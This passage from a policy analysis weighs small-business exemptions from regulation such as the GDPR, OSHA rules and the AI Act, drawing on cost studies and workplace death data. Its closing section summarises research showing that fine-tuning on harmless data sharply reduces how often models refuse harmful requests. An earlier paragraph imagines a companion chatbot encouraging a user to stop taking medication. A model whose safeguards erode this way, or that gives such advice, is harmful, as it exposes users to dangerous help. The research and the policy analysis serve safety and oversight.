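*Does Size Matter?*, an economic analysis of small business exemptions, reaches a similar result with a more general model. In that model, exempting small firms remains efficient even when costs and benefits don't rise in a straight line with size. Without any fixed cost, though, whether an exemption is efficient depends on the rule's particular costs and benefits.

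Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2013), in *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses?*, trace the idea of "tiering", or setting different requirements for firms of different sizes, to the economists Brock and Evans, who argued for it in 1985. Brock and Evans held that tiered rules can leave some people better off than uniform ones would, and nobody worse off. But their assumptions made the regulator's task much easier. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, notes that their regulations were really taxes on output, and that they assumed the government could observe each firm's type.

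Kaplow drops that assumption. In this model, firms differ in productivity, the regulator sees only their output, and compliance has a fixed cost and a per-unit cost, like F and c above. Regulated output still does some harm, but less per unit than exempt output. Firms also choose how much to produce, which is fixed in the simple formula, so some will cut output to get under the threshold.

Higher compliance costs need not justify a more generous exemption. Suppose legislators raise the threshold a little. The firm that now drops below it could earn the same profit by complying at full output as by shrinking to the exempt size, so it loses as much on sales as it saves on compliance. Firms already at the threshold can grow slightly, but they weren't paying compliance costs. The saving in compliance costs therefore cancels out, leaving mostly the change in harm to weigh, and harm can rise or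 fall. For example, a firm that serves 100,000 people under regulation at €2 of harm each does €200,000 of harm. If it shrinks to an exempt size of 30,000 people and does €5 of harm to each, the total falls to €150,000. If the exempt size is 50,000, the total rises to €250,000.

Kaplow also shows that a rule can be worthwhile even if it makes no product safer, because its cost drives out firms whose output did more harm than good. This partly supports the view that a clinic which can't afford to test a triage tool shouldn't offer one. But if the assistant gets most patients seen sooner and the clinic group abandons it because of the cost of compliance, those patients lose a benefit that the cut-off formula leaves out. A legislator who wants to count that loss has to know whether the untested tool does more good than harm, and the testing was supposed to establish that.

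### What the GDPR cost firms

The AI Act's main duties have not yet taken effect, so the best evidence on costs comes from older laws. The GDPR is the most similar. It applies to firms of every size, governs data held on computers, and imposes both fixed costs, such as appointing a data protection officer, and costs that grow with the amount of data, such as answering customers' deletion requests.

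In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2024) used monthly records from a large cloud-computing provider, covering tens of thousands of firms from 2015 to 2021. They compared EU firms with similar US firms in the same industries, before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Two years after that, the EU firms stored 26% less data than the US firms and did 15% less processing.

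To express those changes as a cost, Demirer and colleagues estimated how firms combine data with computing power. The two are strong complements, so when one becomes more expensive, a firm can't easily substitute the other. The fall in storage was about what they would expect if the GDPR had raised the cost of data by 20%.

Data is a small part of what firms pay for. It makes up only 19% of the combined cost of data and computing, so a 20% rise in its price adds just under 4% to that combined cost. Data and computing together are about 12% of a typical software firm's costs and less in other industries. Production costs therefore rose by 0.47% for software firms, 0.15% for services and 0.06% for manufacturing. Across the EU firms in these industries, the increase still came to about €16 billion a year.

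The increase was not the same for everyone. Demirer and colleagues sorted firms into fifths by number of employees:

| Size of firm | Increase in the cost of data |
|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 25% |
| Second | 22% |
| Third | 21% |
| Fourth | 17% |
| Largest fifth | 13% |

The study didn't measure fixed costs, so this gradient doesn't prove the fixed-cost argument, though people sometimes cite it as proof. A data protection officer's salary, for example, doesn't change how many extra gigabytes a firm chooses to store, so the method can't detect it. The gradient suggests that small firms have a second disadvantage, a higher c in the formula, perhaps because larger firms have better tools and staff for the job. The worked example above gave the clinic group and the hospital network the same c, which probably understated the clinic group's costs.

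The surveys are of limited help in estimating fixed costs. Demirer and colleagues cite estimates that GDPR compliance costs from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large ones. The lower figure can't be typical for a small firm, since it would take up most of the companion firm's annual sales.

Profits should reflect every kind of cost, including fixed ones. The most widely circulated estimate comes from *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), which compared firms in 61 countries by how much their industries sold to the EU. Exposed firms' profits fell by 8% and their sales by 2%. Among technology firms with fewer than 500 employees, profits fell by almost twice the average, while large technology firms showed no significant effect.

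The estimate that profits fell by 8% comes from a draft, and the published estimate is much smaller. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) narrowed the sample to 31 countries, left out EU companies, counted only sales to consumers as exposure, and adjusted for swings in the EU economy unrelated to privacy law. Across the full sample, the effect on profits was no longer distinguishable from zero. Profits fell by 2.1% at technology firms with more exposure to EU consumers, but their sales didn't change.

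The evidence on size is also weaker in the later version. When Frey and Presidente measured size by employees, the fall in profits was about two percentage points larger for small firms. When they used total assets, only small firms showed a significant fall. When they used sales, there was no difference. They counted a firm as small if it was below its country's average. Their database leans heavily towards large, old and productive companies, so very few of their small firms would resemble the companion firm. They advise caution about the size results and don't necessarily regard even the main finding as causal.

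Much of F may be a one-off cost, which a firm can spread over several years. Frey and Presidente found that exposed technology firms had higher "extra" expenses, the accounting term for costs that don't recur, but not higher operating expenses. The effect on profits also faded from 2019. If the clinic group's €60,000 had been a single payment covering five years, F would be €12,000 a year, and the cut-off would fall from about 17,000 messages to 6,000. But the wage bill also rose, which looks more like a permanent cost, and the studies that *Does Size Matter?* surveyed found that large firms keep their cost advantage long after a rule is introduced.

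*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviews the wider literature and finds that most studies, though not all, report harm to firms. It also stresses that firms unaffected by the GDPR, which all these studies need for comparison, are hard to find.

### What American firms spend

US data on compliance spending go back further and cover many more small firms. Becker and colleagues used a Census Bureau survey of what manufacturing plants spent on controlling pollution in various years between 1974 and 2005, with about 320,000 yearly records from individual plants. They compared plants in the same industry, state and year, and found that spending per dollar of output rose with the size of both the plant and the firm that owned it. This is the opposite of what would be expected if fixed costs dominated.

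Part of the explanation is that 51% of plants with fewer than 50 employees reported no spending on pollution control, compared with 5% of those with 1,000 or more. Becker and colleagues give three reasons spending might differ by size: the law may require less of small plants, inspectors may visit them less often, and compliance may cost them more per unit. The study measures the net result of all three. It shows that small manufacturers were not paying more than large ones under the rules as written and enforced, but it does not show what they would have paid if held to the same standard.

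Studies for the US Small Business Administration, a federal agency, had claimed the reverse. In the best known, Crain and Crain (2010) estimated that the cost per employee of environmental rules was almost five times higher at small businesses than at large ones. Becker and colleagues report that the economist Winston Harrington called an earlier claim from this series, about economies of scale in pollution control, "utterly without foundation". He objected that the analysts had relied on the result for firm size measured by employees and ignored the opposite result for size measured by sales.

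The broadest study, *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023), covers federal, state and local rules, including those on workplace safety. It estimates the share of a firm's wage bill that goes to complying with regulation. The study scored 19,636 work tasks from a government database by how closely each related to regulation, then combined the scores with data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014.

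The smallest firms spent about 1.1% of wages on compliance. The share rose to 1.67% at around 500 employees and then fell, so that mid-sized firms spent about 18% more of their wages on compliance than the largest firms did. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to legal requirements that increase as firms grow. They attribute the fall to larger firms' ability to hire compliance specialists and spread their salaries over more workers, as the fixed-cost argument predicts. They also tested whether lax enforcement kept costs down at small firms and found no sign that it had much effect.

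The low figure for the smallest firms probably understates their costs, because it leaves out the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, as well as fees for outside lawyers and accountants. Trebbi and colleagues defend leaving out the fees by citing industry surveys in which outside advisers account for only 3% to 9% of compliance spending. But a company of six has nobody on the payroll to do this work, so it is more likely than a bank to hire outside advisers. The study also doesn't separate OSHA's rules from the rest, so it doesn't show whether the costs of workplace safety rules vary with firm size in the same way.

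*Employment and output effects of federal regulations on small business* (2023) reports a rival estimate for US regulation as a whole, in which Crain and Crain put the cost in 2014 at $11,724 per employee for firms with fewer than 50 staff and $9,083 for those with more than 100. Even if those numbers are right, the gap is 29%, much smaller than the fivefold difference claimed for environmental rules four years earlier.

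I would not read the American results as a refutation of the fixed-cost argument.

Small firms spend less on compliance partly because legislators have exempted them from many rules, and their costs rise as they outgrow the exemptions. Trebbi and colleagues found the highest costs at around 500 staff, which undercuts the assumption that the burden falls steadily with size. This finding also lends some support to the EU's small mid-cap category, which includes firms of that size whether its ceiling is 1,000 staff, as in Omnibus IV, or 750, as in the AI Act. But the evidence is American and predates the current wave of AI.

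### The GDPR's exemption from record-keeping

Article 30 of the GDPR requires organisations to keep a written record of what personal data they process, why, and with whom they share it. Article 30(5) excuses those with fewer than 250 employees, but not if any of the following is true:

- the processing is likely to put people's rights at risk;
- the processing is more than occasional;
- it involves sensitive data, such as health records, or data on criminal convictions.

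The second condition removes most of the exemption. A bakery that pays its staff every month processes their data regularly, so it has to keep a record of at least that processing.

The wider record-keeping exemption in Omnibus IV covers firms with fewer than 1,000 employees and no high-risk processing. In *A view from Brussels*, an opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Roccia expects it to change "barely anything". A firm must still work out whether its processing is high-risk and carry out a formal impact assessment where the GDPR requires one. Many firms must still appoint a data protection officer, and those firms generally have to keep the records anyway. Roccia also expects many exempt firms to continue keeping records, because they need to know what data they hold to meet their other legal obligations.

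None of the three example firms would gain much. The clinic group handles health data at scale and the companion firm stores intimate conversations, so both would very probably count as high-risk, and the retailer has too many employees. A wholesaler with 300 staff and an ordinary customer list might save some work, but it would first have to pay someone to confirm that it qualifies, which is another fixed cost. Any AI law that exempts small firms only where the risk is low would have the same problem. The low-risk condition protects people, but firms would spend part of what they save on checking that they meet it.

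### Where the AI Act figures come from

People arguing about what the AI Act will cost small firms often cite €400,000 for a small business and 17% on top of the price of an AI system. Both figures go back to a study that the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies prepared for the European Commission in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal.

The study estimated the cost of the work that the proposal would require for a hypothetical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, including documentation, data checks, human oversight and accuracy testing. The total was about €29,000, or 17% of the development cost, assuming that the firm did none of this work already. A company that routinely tests its products would pay less. The Commission's proposal gave a much lower estimate for the same system, €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.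 It put the cost of human oversight for firms that use such a system at €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

A percentage is also a strange way to express a largely fixed cost. If the clinic group spent €20,000 fine-tuning its model, €29,000 of compliance work would be 145% of the development cost. For a system that cost €5 million to develop, the same work would be about 0.6%.

The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, published the €400,000 figure in 2021 as the most that a small or medium-sized business would pay to deploy a high-risk system. Most of it is for the quality management system, which would cost up to about €330,000 to set up and €71,000 a year to maintain, according to the Commission's study. The Center concluded that the expense would cut the profits of a firm with a turnover of €10 million by 40%, which implies a profit of €1 million before this expense.

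The figure is the top of a range, for a firm with no quality system, and it attributes the whole set-up cost to one product in one year. It also assigns to a deployer a cost that the Act mostly places on providers. Under the Act, a retailer that buys a finished hiring tool doesn't need a quality management system. The clinic group is probably a provider, so it would need one, though it may qualify for the simplified version.

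The clinic group in the worked example would still be regulated even at the high estimate of €330,000. Spread over five years, that is €66,000 a year, and maintenance brings F to about €137,000. The cut-off rises to about 34,000 messages, and the group handles 60,000. On those numbers the duty is still worth its cost to society, but a group of 40 people might well decide that the assistant is not worth €167,000 a year to them.

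### Help, shared work and cheaper paperwork

The fixed-cost argument is weakest where a duty is worthwhile for society but a small firm can't afford it. Someone else must then bear the burden, and an exemption shifts it to patients as missed emergencies. A subsidy or free testing would relieve the clinic group just as well and keep the protection. An exemption makes more sense below q*, where the duty isn't worth its cost no matter who pays.

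Suppliers can also cover part of F. Suppose €45,000 of the clinic group's €60,000 goes on work that every firm using the same base model would otherwise repeat, such as describing how the model was trained and testing it for known failures. If the provider does this once for 300 customers, each customer's share is €150. The group's fixed cost drops to about €15,000, and the cut-off falls to 6,700 messages. Colorado's 2024 act applied this logic by letting small deployers rely on the developer's impact assessment.

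Fine-tuning limits this, just as it limited the Colorado relief. Documents about the original training remain useful, but the clinic group has to repeat the tests of how the model behaves. The provider of a hosted model could rerun a standard set of tests on every customer's version at little extra cost. If the group downloaded the weights, it would need to run the tests itself, though the provider or anyone else could publish them.

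AI tools may also shrink F. Much of this fixed cost comes from reading rules, drafting documents and writing test cases, and language models can do a good deal of that work. The GDPR offers a partial precedent. Chen and colleagues found that patent applications by technology firms rose by about 30% after it took effect, and describe new patents for software that manages users' consent to data sharing. Frey and Presidente report faster patenting in fields related to the GDPR. Neither study shows that these inventions lowered costs for small firms, although the fading effect on profits is consistent with lower costs.

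If automation cut the clinic group's F from €60,000 to €20,000, the cut-off would drop to about 7,800 messages. Cheaper compliance therefore weakens the case for exempting small firms, and a threshold that made sense in 2024 could be far too generous a few years later. The cut-off may fall by less than this for two reasons. First, regulators may have to read many more documents, most of them fluent but some wrong, which would raise E. Second, the expensive part of a safety case is often the evidence. A model can draft the clinic group's technical file in an afternoon, but someone still has to find out what happened to the patients whose messages the assistant ranked as routine.

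## Accident rates at small firms

Supporters of exemptions often assume that small firms do little harm, so that a duty would prevent little. The assumption can mean any of three things:

- Total harm: small firms cause few of the accidents.
- Harm per person: a small firm's workers or customers are less likely to get hurt than a large firm's.
- Harm prevented per inspection: a regulator who visits a small firm protects few people.

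Suppose 5% of the workers in an eight-person workshop suffer a serious injury each year, compared with 1% in a 400-person factory. The workshop is five times as dangerous to work in, but it averages 0.4 serious injuries a year while the factory averages 4. An inspection that halves the risk prevents 0.2 injuries a year at the workshop and 2 at the factory. A legislator could cite the injury rates to argue for stricter rules for small firms, or the number of injuries prevented to argue for leaving them alone.

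The best evidence comes from US workplace safety. Congress has long exempted the smallest employers from routine inspections, and researchers have counted deaths by both firm size and workplace size.

### OSHA's rider for employers with ten or fewer workers

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces federal workplace safety law. Congress funds it through annual appropriations acts, which usually include conditions, called riders, on how the agency may spend the money. OSHA's *Enforcement Exemptions and Limitations under the Annual Appropriations Act* (2024) explains the rider for small employers in low-hazard industries. An employer has to pass two tests:

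- It has ten or fewer employees and has not had more than ten at any time in the previous 12 months.
- Its industry has a below-average rate of injuries and illnesses that lead to days off work, restricted duties or a transfer to another job.

The 12-month look-back makes the size test strict. A shop with eight staff that takes on three more for December fails the test until a year after they leave.

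The rider leaves the safety standards in place but stops OSHA from making programmed safety inspections, the routine visits that it schedules itself. The agency may still do the following:

- inspect for health hazards, with the usual citations and fines;
- respond to a complaint from a current employee, although it can fine the employer only for wilful violations or for failing to correct a problem in time;
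- act on an imminent danger;
- investigate an accident that kills a worker or puts two or more in hospital;
- investigate retaliation against workers who use their safety rights;
- offer advice and training, and carry out surveys.

An accident that puts one worker in hospital, or in which a worker loses a hand, is therefore not enough on its own to allow an inspection, though the employer must still report it. If inspectors find hazards and then learn that the rider covers the employer, OSHA cannot send a warning letter. If a farm has ten or fewer employees outside the family and has had no temporary labour camp in the past year, OSHA cannot investigate even a death there or offer the farmer any training.

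The rider for low-hazard industries combines size with risk, as the GDPR's record-keeping exemption does, but employers can tell much more easily whether they qualify. They don't have to assess their own risk, because OSHA publishes a list of low-hazard industries each year. The drawback is that a dangerous small firm in a low-hazard industry also qualifies.

The test also counts only injuries to workers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026), employers in professional and technical services reported 0.7 cases per 100 full-time workers in 2025, and those in the information sector reported 0.8, compared with 2.3 across private industry. The six-person companion firm would very probably count as a small employer in a low-hazard industry, even if its chatbot harmed its users.

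### The RAND study of 17,481 deaths

In *Are Small Businesses Riskier Than Larger Ones?*, Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues (2006) summarised a study they had done for RAND, a US research organisation. They compared the 17,481 deaths that OSHA investigated from 1992 to 2001 with census figures on employment. They studied deaths mainly because small employers often fail to report lesser injuries. The study leaves out highway crashes and assaults because OSHA rarely investigates them.

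The researchers had good reasons to expect more deaths at small firms, which seldom employ safety specialists. RAND's full report cites a survey from the early 1980s in which 2% of workplaces with 8 to 99 workers had safety or industrial hygiene staff, compared with 59% of those with 500 or more. Small firms also have less financial reason to be careful, because OSHA fines them less and their insurance premiums depend less on their safety. Insurers base a large firm's premium for workers' injuries on its own accident record, but a small firm has too few accidents for its record to be a reliable guide. In an example from North Carolina, a firm's own record had no effect on its premium if its expected losses were $15,000, and full effect if they were $1 million.

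At first, the results fitted these expectations. Firms with fewer than 20 workers had the highest death rate in four of the five main sectors. But a small firm has only small workplaces, while a large firm may have both small and large ones, so the researchers separated firm size from the size of the establishment, or site, where the death occurred. The table from their brief gives yearly deaths per 100,000 manufacturing workers.

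| Workers at the site | Firm with 1 to 19 workers | 20 to 49 | 50 to 99 | 100 to 249 | 250 to 499 | 500 to 999 | 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 19 | 3.4 | 21.7 | 24.3 | 22.7 | 14.5 | 21.4 | 8.2 |
| 20 to 49 | | 2.3 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 50 to 99 | | | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 100 to 249 | | | | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 250 to 499 | | | | | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
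| 500 to 999 | | | | | | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 or more | | | | | | | 1.1 |

Within firms of any given size, the smallest sites had by far the highest death rate. But among sites with 1–19 workers, those in the smallest firms had the lowest rate, at 3.4. The rate was 14.5 to 24.3 in firms with 20 to 999 workers, and 8.2 in firms with 1,000 or more.

### Why the link with firm size mostly disappears

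If we ignore site size, large manufacturers look much safer than small ones. Those with 1,000 or more workers had 1.4 deaths per 100,000, compared with 3.3 at those with fewer than 20. This is because large firms have large sites. RAND's death counts and rates imply that fewer than 1% of workers at the largest manufacturers were at sites with under 20 people, and more than half were at sites with at least 500, so the high death rate at their small sites has little effect on their average. Among sites of the same size, large firms are no longer consistently safer.

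The pattern was similar in transport and services, but in wholesale and retail the largest firms had the safest small sites. In wholesale, those sites had 0.96 deaths per 100,000, compared with 1.47 at the smallest firms. In retail, the rates were 0.22 and 0.44.

Mendeloff and colleagues suggest that the good record of small single-site firms may justify lighter regulation there, but whether that record is good depends on the comparison. A 15-person firm with one site had a much lower death rate than a 15-person branch of a company with 200 workers. The diagonal of the table, where firm and site are in the same size class, consists mostly of single-site firms, except in the largest class. From the smallest class to the largest, the rates there are 3.4, 2.3, 2.5, 2.4, 2.8, 3.0 and 1.1, so the smallest firms had the highest rate, though not by much. In services, the rate on the diagonal is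 0.81 in the smallest class and 0.13 in the largest. The diagonal is the better guide for a deployer with one office, and it gives no reason to think that such a firm is safer because it is small.

Death rates also depend heavily on the type of work. The brief doesn't mention that the table leaves out logging. Most logging takes place at very small sites, where it killed 94.5 workers per 100,000 a year. Including it roughly doubles the rate at the smallest manufacturing firms, from 3.4 to 6.9, which is close to the 7.7 at small sites of the largest firms.

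RAND also compared sites within 29 narrower industries. The smallest sites had the highest death rate in 21 of them, but the differences by size were generally smaller than in whole sectors. Small and large sites may do different work even within an industry. RAND doubted, for example, that a steel mill with 50 workers does the same work as one with 1,000.

### Owners on site, or a counting problem

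RAND's researchers suggested that a small site may be safer when it is the whole firm because the owner is often there and may feel more responsible for the workers than a hired manager would. This was the only explanation they could think of, and they called it speculative. They had no earlier evidence that an owner's presence improves safety, and they didn't know whether the owners in their data were on site at all.

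Counting errors may explain part of the pattern. The figures that include logging imply that manufacturers with 20 to 49 workers had fewer than 2% of their employees at sites with under 20 people, but 80 of their 394 deaths (20%) at those sites. OSHA's investigators took the number of workers at a site from a company official and did not check it. If the official at a single-site firm of 25 counted only the 15 people on shift, a death there would be recorded under sites with fewer than 20 workers, while the census would count all 25 workers in the next size category.

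Such errors in 63 of the 394 deaths could produce the whole difference, because at the death rate of the smallest firms, those small sites would have had about 17 deaths instead of 80. RAND thought its broad size classes made serious errors unlikely. But it left construction out of most of its analysis because a similar mismatch produced an implausible rate of 1,507 deaths per 100,000 at small sites of firms with 20 to 49 workers.

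RAND also ran a regression on 190,040 inspections of manufacturing sites from 1984 to 1995, taking both firm size and site size from OSHA's own files and controlling for location, union presence and year. Small sites were again the most dangerous, and small sites in mid-sized firms were again more dangerous than small single-site firms, so miscounting is probably not the whole explanation.

The table and the regression gave opposite results for larger sites. In the table, sites with 250–499 workers had about twice the death rate when the firm was in the same size class as when it had 1,000 or more workers, but in the regression they had half the risk. Single-site firms were safer than larger firms with sites of the same size, and that difference was statistically significant, but many of the other differences between firm sizes were not. The routine inspections in the data also excluded sites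 with fewer than 11 workers, so the regression is a poor guide to firms as small as the companion firm.

The two RAND documents also differ on how much of the difference in death rates is explained by greater noncompliance at small workplaces. Mendeloff and colleagues write in the brief that it can explain most of the difference, while the full report attributes only some of the difference to it. The full report's claim is easier to defend. Where federal OSHA enforced the law, inspectors cited serious violations in 72% of deaths at manufacturing sites with 1–19 workers and 54% at those with 1,000 or more. In states with their own enforcement agencies, the figures were 60% and 67%. A citation also doesn't prove that the violation caused the death.

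### What one inspection can prevent

Even if small sites are more dangerous, it doesn't follow that regulators should inspect them more often. The expected benefit of an inspection is:

harm prevented = workers × risk per worker × share of the risk removed

RAND gives the example of a site with eight workers, the average for sites with fewer than 20. If each worker there faces five times the usual risk, the site has the same expected harm as one with 40 workers at the usual risk. If an inspection removes the same share of the risk at every site, inspecting a site with more than 40 workers at the usual risk prevents more harm than inspecting the eight-worker site.

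Actual death rates lead to a similar conclusion. Manufacturing sites with 1–19 workers had 4.9 deaths per 100,000 workers a year, excluding logging, and those with 50–99 had 2.6. At these rates, an eight-person site would average one death in about 2,600 years, and a 75-person site one in about 500. Each inspection also takes some fixed time, such as travel, so inspecting five sites with 20 workers each takes much longer than inspecting one site with 100.

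The effect of inspections may depend on the size of the site. RAND cites research by Gray and Mendeloff covering 1992 to 1998, which found that inspections reduced injuries by a larger percentage at sites with fewer than 100 workers and had no detectable effect at sites with more than 250. If inspecting a large site really prevents no injuries, an inspector prevents more by visiting a small one, however few people work there.

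Inspections had this effect only when OSHA found serious violations and imposed penalties. Inspections without penalties on average did nothing or made matters slightly worse, perhaps because managers concluded that their sites were safe. Under the rider, OSHA can seldom fine a small employer for violations it finds after a safety complaint, so those inspections may achieve little. Ending the exemption might not save many lives either. Since 1984, death rates at sites exempt from routine inspections had fallen at least as much as at larger sites.

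For AI, the formula should use the number of users instead of workers. The companion firm could easily be the best use of an inspector's day if we count its two million users, even though it looks like the worst if we count its staff.

### Recent figures and missing reports

National injury statistics seem to contradict the RAND study. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfatal occupational injury and illness rates by establishment size* (2025) shows the lowest rate at the smallest workplaces. In 2023, private employers reported 1.0 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers at sites with 1–10 employees, 3.1 at sites with 50–249 and 2.7 at sites with 1,000 or more.

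These are injuries that employers chose to record. Reilly, Wang and Rosenman (2022), in *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*, checked employers' reports in Michigan against hospitals' reports, matching the two by name, company, date and injury. Employers there must tell the state's OSHA programme within 24 hours if a work injury puts someone in hospital. Hospitals separately report work injuries to a state surveillance system.

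One study found 2,887 workers who had been hospitalized from 2016 to 2018, but employers had reported only 1,260 of them, or 44%. Companies with 250 or more employees reported 68% of their cases, those with 11–249 reported 48%, and those with ten or fewer reported 33%.

Even these percentages are probably too high, because nobody counted the cases that both employers and hospitals missed. A stricter measure is the percentage of hospital-reported workers whose employers had reported them too. It was 18% at the smallest firms, 32% in the middle group and 48% at the largest. The table uses both sets of percentages to adjust the national injury rates.

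| Workers at the site | Reported injuries per 100 workers, 2023 | Adjusted by share of all known Michigan cases | Adjusted by share of hospital-reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| 11–49 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| 50–249 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| 250–999 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| 1,000+ | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.6 |

This adjustment is crude. It applies one state's figures to the whole country, and it treats failing to phone in a hospital case as the same as leaving an injury out of the company's records. Reilly and colleagues also measured company size, while the national rates are by site size. But the adjustment shows that missing reports could easily create the apparent safety of very small workplaces. On the stricter measure, the smallest and largest sites have the same injury rate.

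California data support the same conclusion. From 1992 to 2001, manufacturing sites with 1–19 workers had 11% of the state's manufacturing workers, 18% of the reported hospital cases and 32% of the deaths, according to RAND. If small employers hide or overlook minor injuries more often than serious ones, their share of reported cases should rise with severity, as it does here. Another possible explanation is that small sites have deadlier kinds of accident. RAND found electrocutions somewhat more common there, but they could account for only about 0.1 of a typical 4.0 deaths per 100,000.

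Under-reporting may help some employers qualify for the rider. OSHA uses the injury rates employers report to decide which industries are low-hazard. If an industry consists mostly of small firms that under-report injuries, its rate could fall below the national average, and the smallest of those firms would escape routine inspection. Inspectors would have fewer chances to discover the missing reports.

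The missing reports also leave hazards in place. Reilly and colleagues studied 465 inspections at companies of all sizes, each following an injury treated in hospital. Inspectors went only where the hazard seemed correctable, and usually arrived one to six months after the injury. At 53% of the workplaces, the employer had still not fixed the hazard that caused it.

Deaths are much harder to hide. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5,070 fatal work injuries in 2024, or 3.3 per 100,000 full-time workers. The clearest recent figures by size are for construction, where sites with fewer than 20 employees had about half of the deaths but 36.5% of the payroll workforce. Risk & Insurance's *Small Construction Firms Account for Half of Industry Fatalities* (2026) takes these figures from CPWR, a construction safety research centre. From 2011 to 2022, deaths rose by 27.5% at sites with up to ten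 employees and by 39.8% across construction, so the smallest sites' share of deaths fell.

Accident rates in construction are hard to measure because crews move between sites. RAND found that the smallest construction units had 14 times the death rate of the largest when it matched deaths to employment in one way, but almost the same rate when it used another. The recent figures support the view that small construction sites are more dangerous, but they don't separate site size from firm size.

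### Chemical plants, data breaches and AI

Workplace death counts leave out members of the public, whom an AI deployer is more likely to harm than its own staff. Chemical plants are a closer comparison in this respect. Regardless of headcount, the US Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program covers sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals, and requires them to report serious accidents from the previous five years.

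Comparing those sites by size is difficult. Large plants have more tanks and pipes that can leak, so they may have more accidents per site even if they are run more carefully. A highly automated plant has few workers, so one leak gives it a high accident rate per worker. Neither rate measures the danger to people living nearby. A waterworks with a handful of staff may store enough chlorine to threaten a whole neighbourhood.

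Data breaches are closer still to AI failures, because they happen in software and mostly affect customers. In the British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey, large businesses are more likely than small ones to report identifying a breach or attack. But large firms have more employees who might open a malicious email, and they are more likely to have staff and software watching for intruders. A small firm may report no breach because it never noticed one. The survey also counts affected firms, so it can't show whether a customer's data is safer with a large company.

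AI deployers will probably have the same problem with detection. Employers usually know when a worker has broken a leg, yet many in Michigan still failed to report it. The companion firm may never learn that its chatbot encouraged a user to stop taking medication. If regulators rely on deployers' own incident reports, small firms could look safe because they detect fewer incidents and report a smaller share of those they detect.

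The effect of site size is harder to apply to software. Some of it comes from a shortage of safety staff and training, which a small AI firm may also lack. But a factory worker's risk also depends on the machines and the layout of the building, which have no obvious counterpart in a chatbot. A tool that a small team runs inside a mid-sized company might resemble the dangerous small branches in the RAND table if nobody at head office pays attention to it. This is only an analogy, and a counting error may explain part of the branch figures.

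If an owner's presence does protect factory workers, it may do so because the owner sees the danger and knows the workers. A doctor who owns one of the 40-person group's clinics may meet a patient the assistant ranked wrongly. The founders of the companion firm are just as close to their product but never meet most of its users.

In Michigan, researchers could find the missing injuries because hospitals reported them separately from employers. A regulator could similarly check the clinic group by comparing the assistant's rankings with records of patients who later arrived at an emergency department. No comparable outside record exists for the companion firm.

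## How much harm a small deployer of a fine-tuned model can do

Whether regulators can safely exempt a firm like the companion firm depends on how much harm it could do. Some small deployers reach few people, use a fine-tuned model whose safeguards are intact, and are still monitored by the large company that supplies the model. People who expect a small firm to do very little harm usually assume all of this, but regulators can't tell from a firm's headcount whether it is true.

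### Reach without staff

A rough formula for the expected harm from a deployed system is:

harm per year = people reached × harmful failures per person × damage per failure

Headcount has been a poor guide to how many people a software firm reaches since well before language models arrived. Instagram had 13 employees and about 30 million users when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2012. WhatsApp had about 55 employees and 450 million users, or roughly 8 million users per employee, when Facebook agreed to buy it in 2014. By comparison, the companion firm's ratio of 333,000 users per employee is unremarkable.

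Headcount has also become a worse guide to what a firm can build. In 2026 one engineer directing AI agents can do software work that recently took a team, so a firm of six can offer a more complicated product, and change it more often, without hiring anyone.

With enough users, even rare failures add up. If each of the companion firm's two million users has 100 conversations a year, and one in 100,000 goes badly wrong, the firm causes 2,000 harmful conversations a year. At the same failure rate, the retailer's chatbot would get four refunds wrong.

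Most small deployers will never have close to two million users. A florist whose chatbot takes orders may reach a few hundred people, and a mistake means a customer gets the wrong flowers. But an exemption based on headcount covers both the florist and the companion firm, and a few exempt firms can serve more people than all the rest combined. If 10,000 exempt firms have 500 users each and another five have two million each, the five serve 10 million people and the 10,000 serve 5 million.

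### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

Providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with a crime. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights for a different purpose, and nothing in the process preserves the refusals unless someone takes extra steps. A common explanation is that refusals depend on a small part of what the weights encode, which later training easily overwrites. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) report in *SafeTune* that other researchers dispute this, because safety and ability may not be so easy to separate.

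Seth and colleagues also measured the effect. They fine-tuned copies of each of four small open models on harmless data from up to five fields, going through the data once. They compared how often each model refused harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, averaged over seven standard tests. Of the 16 fine-tuned models, 15 refused less often. The table shows the change in percentage points.

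| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

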